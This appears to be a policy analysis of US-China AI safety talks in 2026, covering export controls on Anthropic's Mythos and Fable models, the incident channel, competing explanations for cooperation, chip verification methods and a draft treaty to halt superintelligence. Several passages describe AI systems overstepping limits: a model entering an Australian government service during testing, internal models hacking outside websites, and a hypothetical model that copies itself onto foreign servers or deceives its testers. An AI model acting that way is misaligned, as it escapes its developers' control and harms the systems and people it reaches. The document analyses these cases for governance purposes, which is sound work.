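On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that blocked sensitive questions about hacking and biology. Three days later the US government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

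The export order applied to foreigners in general, so rivalry with China can't fully explain it. It also shows that an alarmed government can restrict access much faster than it can arrange cooperation. The order came three days after Fable's release, while the AI discussion in New York came five and a half months after the Mythos announcement.

Trump's executive order in June set up a framework for AI companies to work with the government on the risks of their models. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this gave American officials something to bring to a dialogue. They also call the episode with Anthropic's models a setback to stable regulation. That is fair, since a foreign government trying to understand American policy would have seen it change twice within a few weeks.

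### The talks in New York and Washington

On 20 September the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. They were there to discuss tariffs and other trade matters, and also held a dialogue on AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described it as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. Trade negotiators led these talks, whereas diplomats and White House technology staff had led the ones in Geneva.

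The advantage of this arrangement is that Bessent and He, unlike the Geneva delegations, had direct access to their leaders and already met regularly. But neither man is an AI specialist, and a dialogue inside a trade negotiation is likely to suffer if the negotiation breaks down.

Before the Washington summit, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the worst risks. On the morning of 24 September, Trump said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi nevertheless urged safeguards at the White House that day (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). According to the Chinese account of the conversation, summarised in Stan's *‘Always under human control’*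 (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

Trump may have misdescribed China's position, or the two accounts could both be true, because Xi's principle of human control doesn't commit China to restricting anything. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two countries were discussing guardrails while Trump publicly rejected them.

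The two governments' written accounts of the results match closely. Both governments announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh of eight items and places the next exchange "in November 2026". The White House said "by November", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House also said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

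The two governments disagree more seriously about what "fairness" means. Both said that their relationship would rest on respect, fairness and reciprocity. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, later said fairness meant rejecting a zero-sum game and not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Bessent says openly that American laboratories must keep their lead. Each government knows what the other wants, so better translation wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

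### What the incident channel leaves undefined

The two governments have not said publicly which incidents are serious enough to report. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted this the day after the summit and added that they had not described what a notification would contain. Seven weeks later, according to EconoTimes, the public statements still did not specify a threshold, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after receiving an alert.

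It is also unclear whether either government has to use the channel. Bessent has said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about incidents involving its own models, which describes an ability rather than a duty. The convention that followed Chernobyl requires a state to give warning. The 1963 hotline memorandum did not require either side to call, but it did settle who would run the line.

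One incident from 2026 shows how hard it could be to set a threshold for reporting. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. The direct harm was small, and it occurred in a country that is not a party to the channel. But China might reasonably want to know that a model had entered a foreign government's system during a company's own tests. An American official could justify either reporting the incident or not reporting it.

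Suppose that a similar model, in training at an American company, enters the network of a Chinese port. Chinese officials see an intrusion from an American data centre. The company's engineers notice after six hours and tell Washington, which sends a message through the channel explaining that the intrusion was an accident. The message is useful only if Beijing believes it, and an American spy agency caught inside the port's network would have good reason to send the same message. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without common criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, one country could mistake the other's technical failure for an attack.

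A Chinese open-weight model would raise a different problem, because users can modify it without its developer's knowledge. If a criminal in a third country used one to attack an American bank, the Chinese government would have nothing to report in advance and might learn about the attack from the news.

Military incidents might not belong in the channel, because in September the two armed forces also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The announcements don't specify which line a government should use if, say, an AI system on a naval drone malfunctioned near a rival's ship. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw the new mechanisms as an effort to make stability between the two leaders more durable. If that was the aim, the announcement had some value even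 before anyone had settled the details.

### A chip rule and the Shenzhen meeting

According to The Straits Times, Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgement in command. He also hoped it would prevent a misunderstanding "between our two systems". China's summary from September had mentioned neither testing nor human judgement.

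Six days later the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rule covered data centres outside China where Chinese companies had been renting computing power to use Nvidia's chips without importing them. AsiaOne reported that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, but Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they tried to build their own.

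The meeting went well despite the chip rule. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The two men talked for an hour, and afterwards the Americans made two claims about AI.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence, that both had a strong interest in it, and that they thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails". He added that they had not gone into the definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he said that he opposed strong regulation of superintelligence and would not allow it. So the phrase comes from Trump's description of a conversation, and he named no measures that would count as guardrails.

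Bessent made the claim about military decisions on CNBC the next day, and his wording changed during the interview. As AsiaOne quotes him, he first said that humans should be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human. A ship's defences that shoot down an incoming missile within seconds, with nobody approving the shot, would break the first rule but probably comply with the other two.

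Beijing's account of the meeting confirms neither claim. Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, reproduces the report by Xinhua, the state news agency. In it, Xi calls for more coordination against the security risks of AI and says that AI must always remain under human control. This is compatible with what Bessent said, but Xi had used almost the same words in July, and the report doesn't mention military decisions or guardrails. The only related remark it attributes to Trump is that he wants to cooperate more on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote on 28 November that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

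| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Nothing in the fact sheet; Bessent describes a protocol on best practices | Foreign Ministry confirms an intergovernmental dialogue |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident channel | An "AI Dialogue" and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November | Trump mentions minimum guardrails; Bessent says humans must be involved in military decisions | Xi calls for coordination on security risks and for human control |

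The September results are the only ones that both governments put in writing. The nuclear statement made in Lima in 2024 was firmer than anything from Shenzhen, because each government published the sentence.

It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. The governments had still not announced a date for it on 17 November, just before the Shenzhen summit. Neither Xinhua's report of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's remarks on his return refer to a separate session of officials. The Korea Times had suggested in September that "the next exchange" might mean the leaders' own meeting. If so, the dialogue was part of an hour-long conversation that also covered trade, Iran and Taiwan, which would have left little time to compare methods of testing models.

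### Whether Mythos restarted the talks

MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement of Mythos the turning point in the movement to restart talks. Geopolitechs, writing before the Beijing summit, suggested only that Mythos might be a very important reason. Neither quotes an official who gave Mythos as the reason. The argument relies mainly on the order of events, and several other things happening at the time could also have led to talks.

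Trump and Xi would have met even if Anthropic had not announced Mythos. At a meeting in South Korea on 30 October 2025, Trump said he would visit China the following April, according to *2026 state visit by Donald Trump to China*. The two governments planned the visit for the first week of April, then moved it to May because of the war with Iran. Had they kept the original date, the leaders would probably have met just before the Mythos announcement, and we can't know whether AI safety would have been on the agenda. The Treasury official's statement also came less than three weeks before the summit, when news about the agenda was likely anyway, and officials may have chosen the topic earlier.

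The trade truce made these meetings much easier to hold. Under the deal reached in South Korea, China agreed to end its retaliation against American chipmakers and effectively remove its controls on rare earths, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). Both governments then had something to lose from a new dispute. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) judges that Beijing was trying to extend the truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls. China could therefore have agreed to talk about AI to keep relations stable without giving up much, even if it was not afraid of Mythos.

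But the truce and the plan for a visit were both in place by November 2025, and official American interest in an AI safety dialogue remained low until April, so something else must explain the change. Mythos is the best candidate, because the Treasury official spoke of non-state actors and Bessent later wanted a protocol to keep AI models out of their hands. We would expect officials to have these concerns if they had just learned that a model could find ways into important software. If they had only wanted a friendly topic for a summit, they could have chosen medical AI.

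The connection with Mythos weakened over the year. The September text covers all "risks and benefits", and in November the Americans gave most publicity to military decisions, which have little to do with criminals who download a model. Mythos probably explains why the Trump administration changed its mind in the spring, but it explains less about what the two governments eventually agreed.

### How far behind China is

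Geopolitechs also suggests that Washington took China more seriously because Chinese models were catching up. If the American government had been confident of a five-year lead, it could have dealt with Mythos by restricting access to it. But if Chinese companies soon built a similar model and released it for anyone to download, American controls would not keep such capabilities from terrorists for long.

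In the spring Amodei put China's frontier systems six to twelve months behind Mythos, and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt estimated a general gap of about six months. The gap looked smaller on some tests. On LMArena, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 27.7 points. Under the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer the American answer about 54% of the time. On expert-level tasks the lead was 46.3 points, which means they would prefer it about 57% of the time. On a test of software repairs, the best American models scored 79.2% and the best Chinese models 78.8%.

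A small difference in scores can represent several months of work, especially if both models already do well on a test. Comparisons of released models also leave out any model a company withholds, as Anthropic at first did with Mythos, so they may understate the American lead.

Amodei's range would put a Chinese equivalent of Mythos between October 2026 and April 2027. Epoch AI and US government testers estimated lags of about seven and eight months, which fall within that range. Almost all Chinese models are open source, as MacCarthy and Schonander note, so anyone could probably download such a model soon after its release. By these estimates, the two governments had at most a year to prepare for the danger the Treasury official described in April, and more than five months of that time passed before their officials held a dialogue on AI.

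The narrowing gap can't explain the timing by itself, because American and Chinese models had been trading places at the top of some rankings since 2025. But it may explain why Washington responded to Mythos by approaching China as well as restricting access. The events of 2026 also partly test the Chinese suspicion that America proposes guardrails whenever its lead is small. The lead was small and Washington did propose talks, but Trump resisted guardrails, and his administration tried to protect the lead by tightening the chip controls. This supports the suspicion that the United States wants to hold China back, but not the idea that it used AI safety talks to do so.

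### The three explanations and the year's events

The table of predictions for the ozone agreement can be applied to this sequence, at least for the lower rungs of the ladder.

Read strictly, the visible-harm explanation fails for talks and warnings, since the two countries agreed to both without an AI disaster. Mythos is more naturally described as a demonstration that caused alarm, though defenders of the explanation can count it as a near miss. In a near miss, such as the Cuban missile crisis, something almost goes wrong, whereas Anthropic found the weaknesses itself and chose when to announce them. It would be encouraging if a demonstration caused the alarm, because companies and governments can arrange demonstrations without hurting anyone.

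The actual harm that Bessent mentioned, attacks that use Chinese models, had the opposite effect and gave him an argument for staying ahead.

The strategic-rivalry explanation predicts that rival states will agree only on measures that hardly affect their competitive positions, and everything agreed in 2026 fits that prediction. The Trump administration was willing to set up a framework for AI companies at home, where it could change the rules at will, but Trump opposed new guardrails with China. The chip rule does affect the competition, but the United States imposed it unilaterally.

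Yet the same events count against the stronger claim that rivalry over chips prevents cooperation altogether. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still called for closer coordination on AI risks. China may have decided that the controls would come whatever it did and that preserving the truce mattered more than protesting.

Rivalry isn't the only explanation for the lack of limits, since Trump objects to strong regulation of superintelligence in general. Xi also didn't publicly offer to restrict Chinese companies in exchange for American restraint. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese analysts feared that moving too quickly towards a two-country arrangement would undermine China's claim to speak for developing countries, which it pursues through the United Nations. That concern is more about China's standing with other countries than its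 race with the United States.

The mutual-understanding explanation is hardest to reconcile with the fact that experts kept meeting while official talks were frozen. Geopolitechs described some of the Americans' understanding of Chinese policy as impressively deep. But the meetings did not restart the official dialogue, which resumed only after political conditions had changed and Mythos had appeared.

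The expert meetings may still have influenced what officials discussed. American participants had argued for early-warning systems, incident reporting and exchanges about testing, because an accident in one country could spread quickly to the other. In September the governments agreed on an incident channel, and in November Bessent expected an exchange of testing methods. Officials could have found these ideas elsewhere, since hotlines are an old idea and testing is an obvious subject. But if the experts did supply them, they had proposals ready when leaders wanted them, like the officials who had proposed better communications before the Cuban crisis.

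A lack of understanding is a more plausible obstacle to making the channel work. The governments have already accepted the idea of a channel, and agreeing on what counts as an incident would barely weaken their position in the race. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher quoted in EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could slow even those.

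Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Tariffs will leave them less time for AI, because the trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. If the truce collapsed and the AI dialogue continued, that would be good evidence that both governments value the dialogue for its own sake. If they extend the truce, it will remain hard to tell whether they are talking about AI because they fear it or because they want to avoid a trade conflict.

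## Whether the obstacle changes with the kind of agreement

In 2026 the United States and China agreed on an incident channel but accepted no limits on AI development. None of the three explanations accounts equally well for both outcomes, but each may be right about a different kind of agreement. On this view, poor mutual understanding holds back exchanges of testing methods, rivalry and weak verification hold back reciprocal limits, and a lack of alarm holds back measures that require large sacrifices, such as halting the most advanced AI development.

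### A different obstacle on each rung

The idea makes sense if a government adds up what it expects to gain and lose from each agreement. The figures below are invented.

| Agreement | Harm avoided | Benefits given up at home | Ground lost to the rival | Secrets lost to inspectors | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of testing methods | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +2 |
| Matching limits on training | 10 | 2 | 6 | 5 | −3 |
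| A halt | 20 | 30 | 15 | 5 | −30 |

If both governments face these figures, exchanging testing methods already benefits them both, and a failure to agree probably means they have misjudged each other. The matching limits fail, but inspections that revealed no secrets would raise their balance to +2. The halt's balance would still be −10 even without rivalry or inspections, because each country would give up so much at home. A government would accept the halt only if it became far more afraid of AI.

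However, more alarm would also help states agree to limits. If officials tripled their estimate of the harm that matching limits would prevent, the balance would rise from −3 to +17, even with the rivalry unchanged. So whether rivalry or too little alarm is the main obstacle to limits depends on which is more likely to change.

Another objection is that the subject of an agreement may matter more than its rung. In 1959 the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases and nuclear explosions in Antarctica and lets the parties inspect one another's stations at any time. The treaty belongs on the top rung, but it was signed at the height of the Cold War and no disaster preceded it. The superpowers could accept inspectors because they had little to hide in Antarctica.

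A small poll by Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, also suggests that the subject matters. Seven former US officials who had negotiated with China and six people involved in unofficial talks or AI safety rated 12 topics for an AI dialogue. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks. One was nuclear risk, and the other was using new models to repair weaknesses in open-source software, which would require close cooperation. The second group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. Kimmel chose many of the participants from personal contacts, and 13 people are too few for exact comparisons, but the ratings varied widely across topics even though every question was about dialogue.

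The incident channel doesn't fully fit the proposal either. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, argued for one less than three weeks after the Geneva talks. Both governments already knew how hotlines worked, but they took more than two years to agree on one. In that time, political conditions and fear of Claude Mythos changed much more than anyone's understanding of the idea.

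### What rivals can safely teach each other

If the proposal is right, better understanding should help most easily with exchanges of testing methods. But these exchanges are difficult partly because nobody knows how to test the models well. According to the Carnegie Endowment, tests in both countries are at an early stage and mostly not standardised, and a model can change after its release as developers update it and users discover new abilities. Two governments could understand each other perfectly and still have unreliable tests. They would need to do joint research, and to do that they would have to work out what they can share.

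In a 2025 paper, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and co-authors considered whether working together in a given area could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give one side an opportunity to harm the other. A partner might, for instance, hide a flaw in software that both countries use. They concluded that two areas may be suitable: methods for verifying claims about AI, and shared protocols (agreed procedures for work such as testing).

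Tests for dangerous abilities are riskier by the same criteria, since they can help a developer build those abilities. Screening orders for synthetic DNA looks safer, because it helps stop terrorists without making anybody's model more capable. Bengio and colleagues include such screening among their research priorities. They also cite Bucknall's paper in support of sharing safety research, but Bucknall contributed to their report, so the two sources are not independent.

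The Center for American Progress goes further, proposing that both countries publish their latest research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) and control. It argues that American laboratories might gain from publishing even if China published nothing, because safer Chinese models are less likely to harm Americans. The argument is weaker for methods that make a model follow orders more reliably, since an army would want those too.

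Whether rivals can safely study verification together matters most for the idea that each kind of agreement has its own obstacle. If they can, a modest form of cooperation could remove an obstacle to a more ambitious one. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, suggest a precedent, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. American scientists measured a nuclear explosion at a Soviet test site, and Soviet scientists measured one in Nevada. In 1974 the two countries had signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, but it did not enter into force until 1990, after they had agreed on better ways to check it. Relations were improving quickly by then, so the experiment may have been only part of the reason the treaty entered into force.

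### What the dialogue should aim for

People who advise the American government disagree about what its talks with China should try to achieve. The disagreement is partly about which obstacle matters most.

| Proposal | What the two governments would do | Obstacle it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety in parallel (Sheehan) | Each reduces risk for its own reasons and learns from the other | Rivalry for binding limits, poor understanding for everything else |
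| Technical exchange (MacCarthy and Schonander) | Experts from government agencies share tests and remedies, with no concessions | Poor understanding and too little confidence |
| Crisis rules and red lines (Paul Triolo) | They agree on what neither should allow and how to handle an emergency | Too little alarm until Mythos, and a rivalry that export controls have made worse |
| Pressure first (McGuire) | They hold narrow talks while the United States tightens chip controls, and accept modest limits later | Rivalry |

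The first two proposals rule out bargaining. Sheehan thinks a government won't do AI safety work well if it does it only as a concession, and says the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials only want to trade safety for chips. MacCarthy and Schonander would start with a short list of risks: hacking, help with weapons, and errors that could cause catastrophic damage to infrastructure. They would not use the talks to press China to restrict its open-source models, because China would see that as an attempt to hold back its companies.

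This approach suits measures that each country would want even if the other did nothing, such as better tests for bioweapons. It can't produce matching limits, because each government would give something up only if the other did too. Sheehan accepts this, treats binding agreements as a bonus and admits that safety in parallel may not be enough. Both proposals therefore rely on the mutual-understanding explanation for less demanding forms of cooperation and accept that rivalry prevents the more demanding ones, at least for now.

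MacCarthy and Schonander quote Triolo as suggesting that the two governments could define red lines around subjects such as AI-assisted hacking, biosecurity, military escalation and the theft of models, but they think the next phase of talks cannot achieve that much. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Triolo argued that Mythos had increased concern in both capitals, and that Washington should at least consider letting China share in defensive uses of such models.

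In the same forum, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says Chinese officials at first dismissed Mythos as American hype. They later worried that American companies could build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese telephone networks and other infrastructure exposed. This fear gives China a reason to want crisis rules, but it could also lead China to build its own Mythos faster. China fears what Americans might do with AI as well as AI itself, so its alarm about the technology is hard to separate from its rivalry with the United States.

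McGuire expects China to refuse any meaningful limit while it believes it can catch up. He proposes tighter chip controls to extend the American lead from about eight months to 18 or 24. He thinks Chinese leaders would then see American AI as a serious danger and accept limits on their own models in return for modest limits on American ones. MacCarthy and Schonander describe such limits as a goal of the dialogue itself, but McGuire says the aim in Beijing should be to create the conditions for a later agreement.

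McGuire's plan has two weaknesses. McGuire says that no AI agreement could be verified today, but expects China to comply once the American lead has grown because superior American AI would detect cheating, and doesn't explain how it would do so. The plan also assumes that an American government with a two-year lead would still agree to restrain itself, although it would need a deal less than it does now. McGuire also considers waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis to change China's priorities, but rejects this as a gamble on disaster.

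Domino Theory reports that experts disagree about whether a safety dialogue requires tighter or looser chip controls. The incident channel required neither. The Americans kept chip controls out of the alert system that Bessent proposed in New York in September, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, and China accepted a channel within days. This supports Sheehan's advice to keep the two subjects separate, but only for a measure that gave neither side an advantage.

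The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends talks and crisis channels but no binding commitments, because America might slow down while China did not. This advice rests on the same rivalry that is said to prevent binding agreements. If American officials follow it, the absence of limits won't show whether China would have accepted any.

### A draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

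The most demanding proposal is to halt the development of superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction, published a draft treaty for this in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would stop companies and governments from building superintelligence until they could do so safely, which might take decades, but would let people keep using existing AI.

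The draft measures a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. It prohibits runs above 10²⁴ operations, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and requires neither for smaller runs. These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the maximum, and OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, 20 times the maximum.

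A fixed limit on training operations restricts developers less as methods improve. If reaching the same ability took a third as many operations each year as the year before, developers could train a model as good as DeepSeek-R1 within the limit after about 15 months. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to check. This ban would be harder to enforce than the limit on training, because a few people with a whiteboard can do some of the research.

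The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice, 16 of them would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a single hidden site could easily break the lower limit but not the upper one. A hundred such sites, with chips worth $50 million, could reach the upper limit in about a week if they lost no time sending data to one another. They would lose some in reality, but inspectors would still have to look for networks of small sites as well as large buildings.

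The United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up. The two powers would therefore bring in other states with benefits such as access to computing power, and with sanctions if necessary. The coalition could also disrupt dangerous projects in countries that refused to join. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan gives up the American lead, could leak sensitive information and creates some risk of authoritarian control.

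They also say that the political will for it doesn't exist yet, but that governments should have a text ready for when it does. This resembles the explanation that visible harm drives cooperation, except that alarm takes the place of harm, and it fits the idea that a lack of alarm is holding back a halt. Some alarm already exists. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were using internally had hacked outside websites, according to the Center for American Progress. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international efforts to slow the automation of AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter.

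Bessent's answer in September was "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If he meant it, rivalry is also an obstacle to a halt, but he may have been giving a convenient reason for a policy the administration already preferred. Alarming news can also make rivalry worse if it convinces officials that AI is powerful as well as dangerous. In the invented table, tripling the harm avoided raises the balance for a halt from −30 to +10. If the same news also doubles the ground lost to the rival, the balance is −5 and the government still refuses.

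### How each side could check

Any limit on training needs a way to find the chips and learn what they are being used for. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, whereas six to 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control. New chips should therefore be fairly easy to track, but the methods for monitoring them differ in what they would reveal to a rival.

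| Method | What it can show | What it gives away | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, with random audits | Where each chip is and who owns it | How much computing power a country has | A way to find chips already sold or smuggled |
| Reports from data centres | When somebody carries out a very large computation | When companies are training new models | Proof that the reports are true |
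| Coded challenges to random chips | Whether a chip is busy | Almost nothing else | A way to tell forbidden work from permitted work |
| Devices built into chips | Whether a chip is training a model or running one | Little, if the device works as intended | Designs that the chip's owner can't tamper with |
| Inspectors inside data centres | Whether chips and equipment match the reports | Possibly the model, its training methods and customers' data | Rules that protect secrets and still allow a real check |
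| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether secret research is going on | Whatever the person knows | Protection for people who talk |

The coded challenges come closest to a check that protects secrets. An auditor sends a problem to a randomly chosen chip, and a late answer suggests that the chip is busy with other work but reveals nothing about the content of that work. If a company secretly uses 1,000 of its 10,000 chips and the auditor challenges 50, the chance of picking at least one of the secretly used chips is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%.

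An auditor's challenge cannot distinguish a chip used to answer customers' questions from one used to train a forbidden model. The method is useful for chips that are supposed to be idle, but most of the world's AI chips have permitted work to do. The auditor also has to know that a chip exists before challenging it.

The best solution would be a device in each chip that could tell training from ordinary use. Scher and colleagues would have the coalition develop such devices and give inspectors continuous physical access until the devices are ready. The most intrusive stage would therefore come first, when the two governments trusted each other least. That is a serious problem if states refuse inspections that reveal too much, as Coe and Vaynman found in other arms negotiations. Rivalry, verification and technical progress are also connected, because a better chip could make a limit acceptable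 to two governments that were still just as hostile.

China would have to trust the devices too. If an American company designed the chip, Chinese officials might suspect that the monitoring device also sent information to American intelligence. Brundage and Werner expect the two countries to verify their commitments by tracking computing power. Joint testing of a device could be the AI version of the 1988 experiment. Belfield warns that this approach becomes less useful if developers find much more efficient methods or learn to spread training across many places.

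### A duty to warn within 24 hours

Suppose the United States and China agreed that each must use their incident channel to warn the other, within 24 hours, of any serious AI incident that might spread from one country to the other. At nine one Monday morning, engineers at a Chinese company discover that an unreleased model has copied itself onto rented servers in Germany. They don't know whether it has copied itself anywhere else.

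The first difficulty is deciding when the 24 hours begin. If they begin when the engineers notice, the Chinese government could break its promise before it knew anything was wrong. If they begin when officials find out, the company can delay telling them, and officials have a reason not to ask. Both countries would need to require companies to report to their own government within a few hours. Elmgren and Koh describe incident reporting inside both countries as underdeveloped in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. The existing telephone link between the two defence ministries wouldn't help, since calls require 48 hours' notice.

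The governments would then have to agree on what counts as serious. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a single event in which an AI system's failure, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The escaped model hasn't hurt anyone by Monday evening, so Chinese officials could say that it doesn't qualify, while American officials would want to know about it. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the September talks covered notification of incidents that threaten national security, a threshold that would leave even more to each government's judgement.

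A list of examples would help more than a general definition. The governments could agree that any model running outside its developer's control for more than an hour counts as an incident, whether or not it has caused damage. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body to work out such definitions and review incidents afterwards. They base the proposal partly on the two countries' existing consultations on safety at sea.

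The warning would give away valuable information. The United States would learn that the Chinese company has a model that can copy itself, and that the company's security is poor. If the warning named the servers, American intelligence might try to obtain the model before the Chinese could delete it. If it described the software weakness the model used to escape, American hackers could use it too. Elmgren and Koh would limit messages to technical facts and leave clearly hostile acts by governments to other channels. But within 24 hours nobody may know whether a government was involved.

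A government that stays silent about an intrusion gains time to repair the damage, avoids embarrassment and keeps its secrets, and it may never have to admit what happened. But if the other side finds out, it might mistake the intrusion for an attack or stop believing later warnings.

Suppose a government would suffer 4 units of harm from warning its rival. If it stays silent, it would suffer 1 unit because the rival can't help contain the model, and another 10 if the rival finds out. If q is the chance that the rival finds out, the expected harm from silence is 10q + 1. This is greater than 4 when q is above 30%, so the government should then give the warning. Each of the three explanations concerns a different part of this calculation.

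| What changes | Warning is worthwhile if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| Rivalry doubles the cost of what the warning reveals | 70% |
| Anger over an earlier cover-up doubles the penalty for silence | 15% |
| An agreed short form halves what the warning reveals | 10% |

With these invented figures, the agreed form does the most good, although different numbers could reverse the order. The chance of discovery also depends on the incident. Outsiders might discover a model on German servers within days, but they might never learn about one that deceived its testers and never left the laboratory. Governments would therefore be most likely to break the duty in cases that outsiders can't detect.

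The obstacle also changes between signing the agreement and using it. The two governments could sign despite their rivalry, because the duty to warn doesn't slow either country's AI development and each might expect to decide for itself what is serious. Rivalry matters far more when the Chinese government has something to hide. Once it has sent the warning, the Americans need to understand the technology and Chinese practice well enough to believe that the escape was an accident.

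A hotline also works only if governments answer it. Elmgren and Koh say that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a collision between military aircraft in 2001. They recommend regular exchanges outside emergencies to keep a new line in working order. If each government had to send a report every month, even when it had nothing to report, a government hiding an escaped AI model would have to make a false statement rather than just stay silent.
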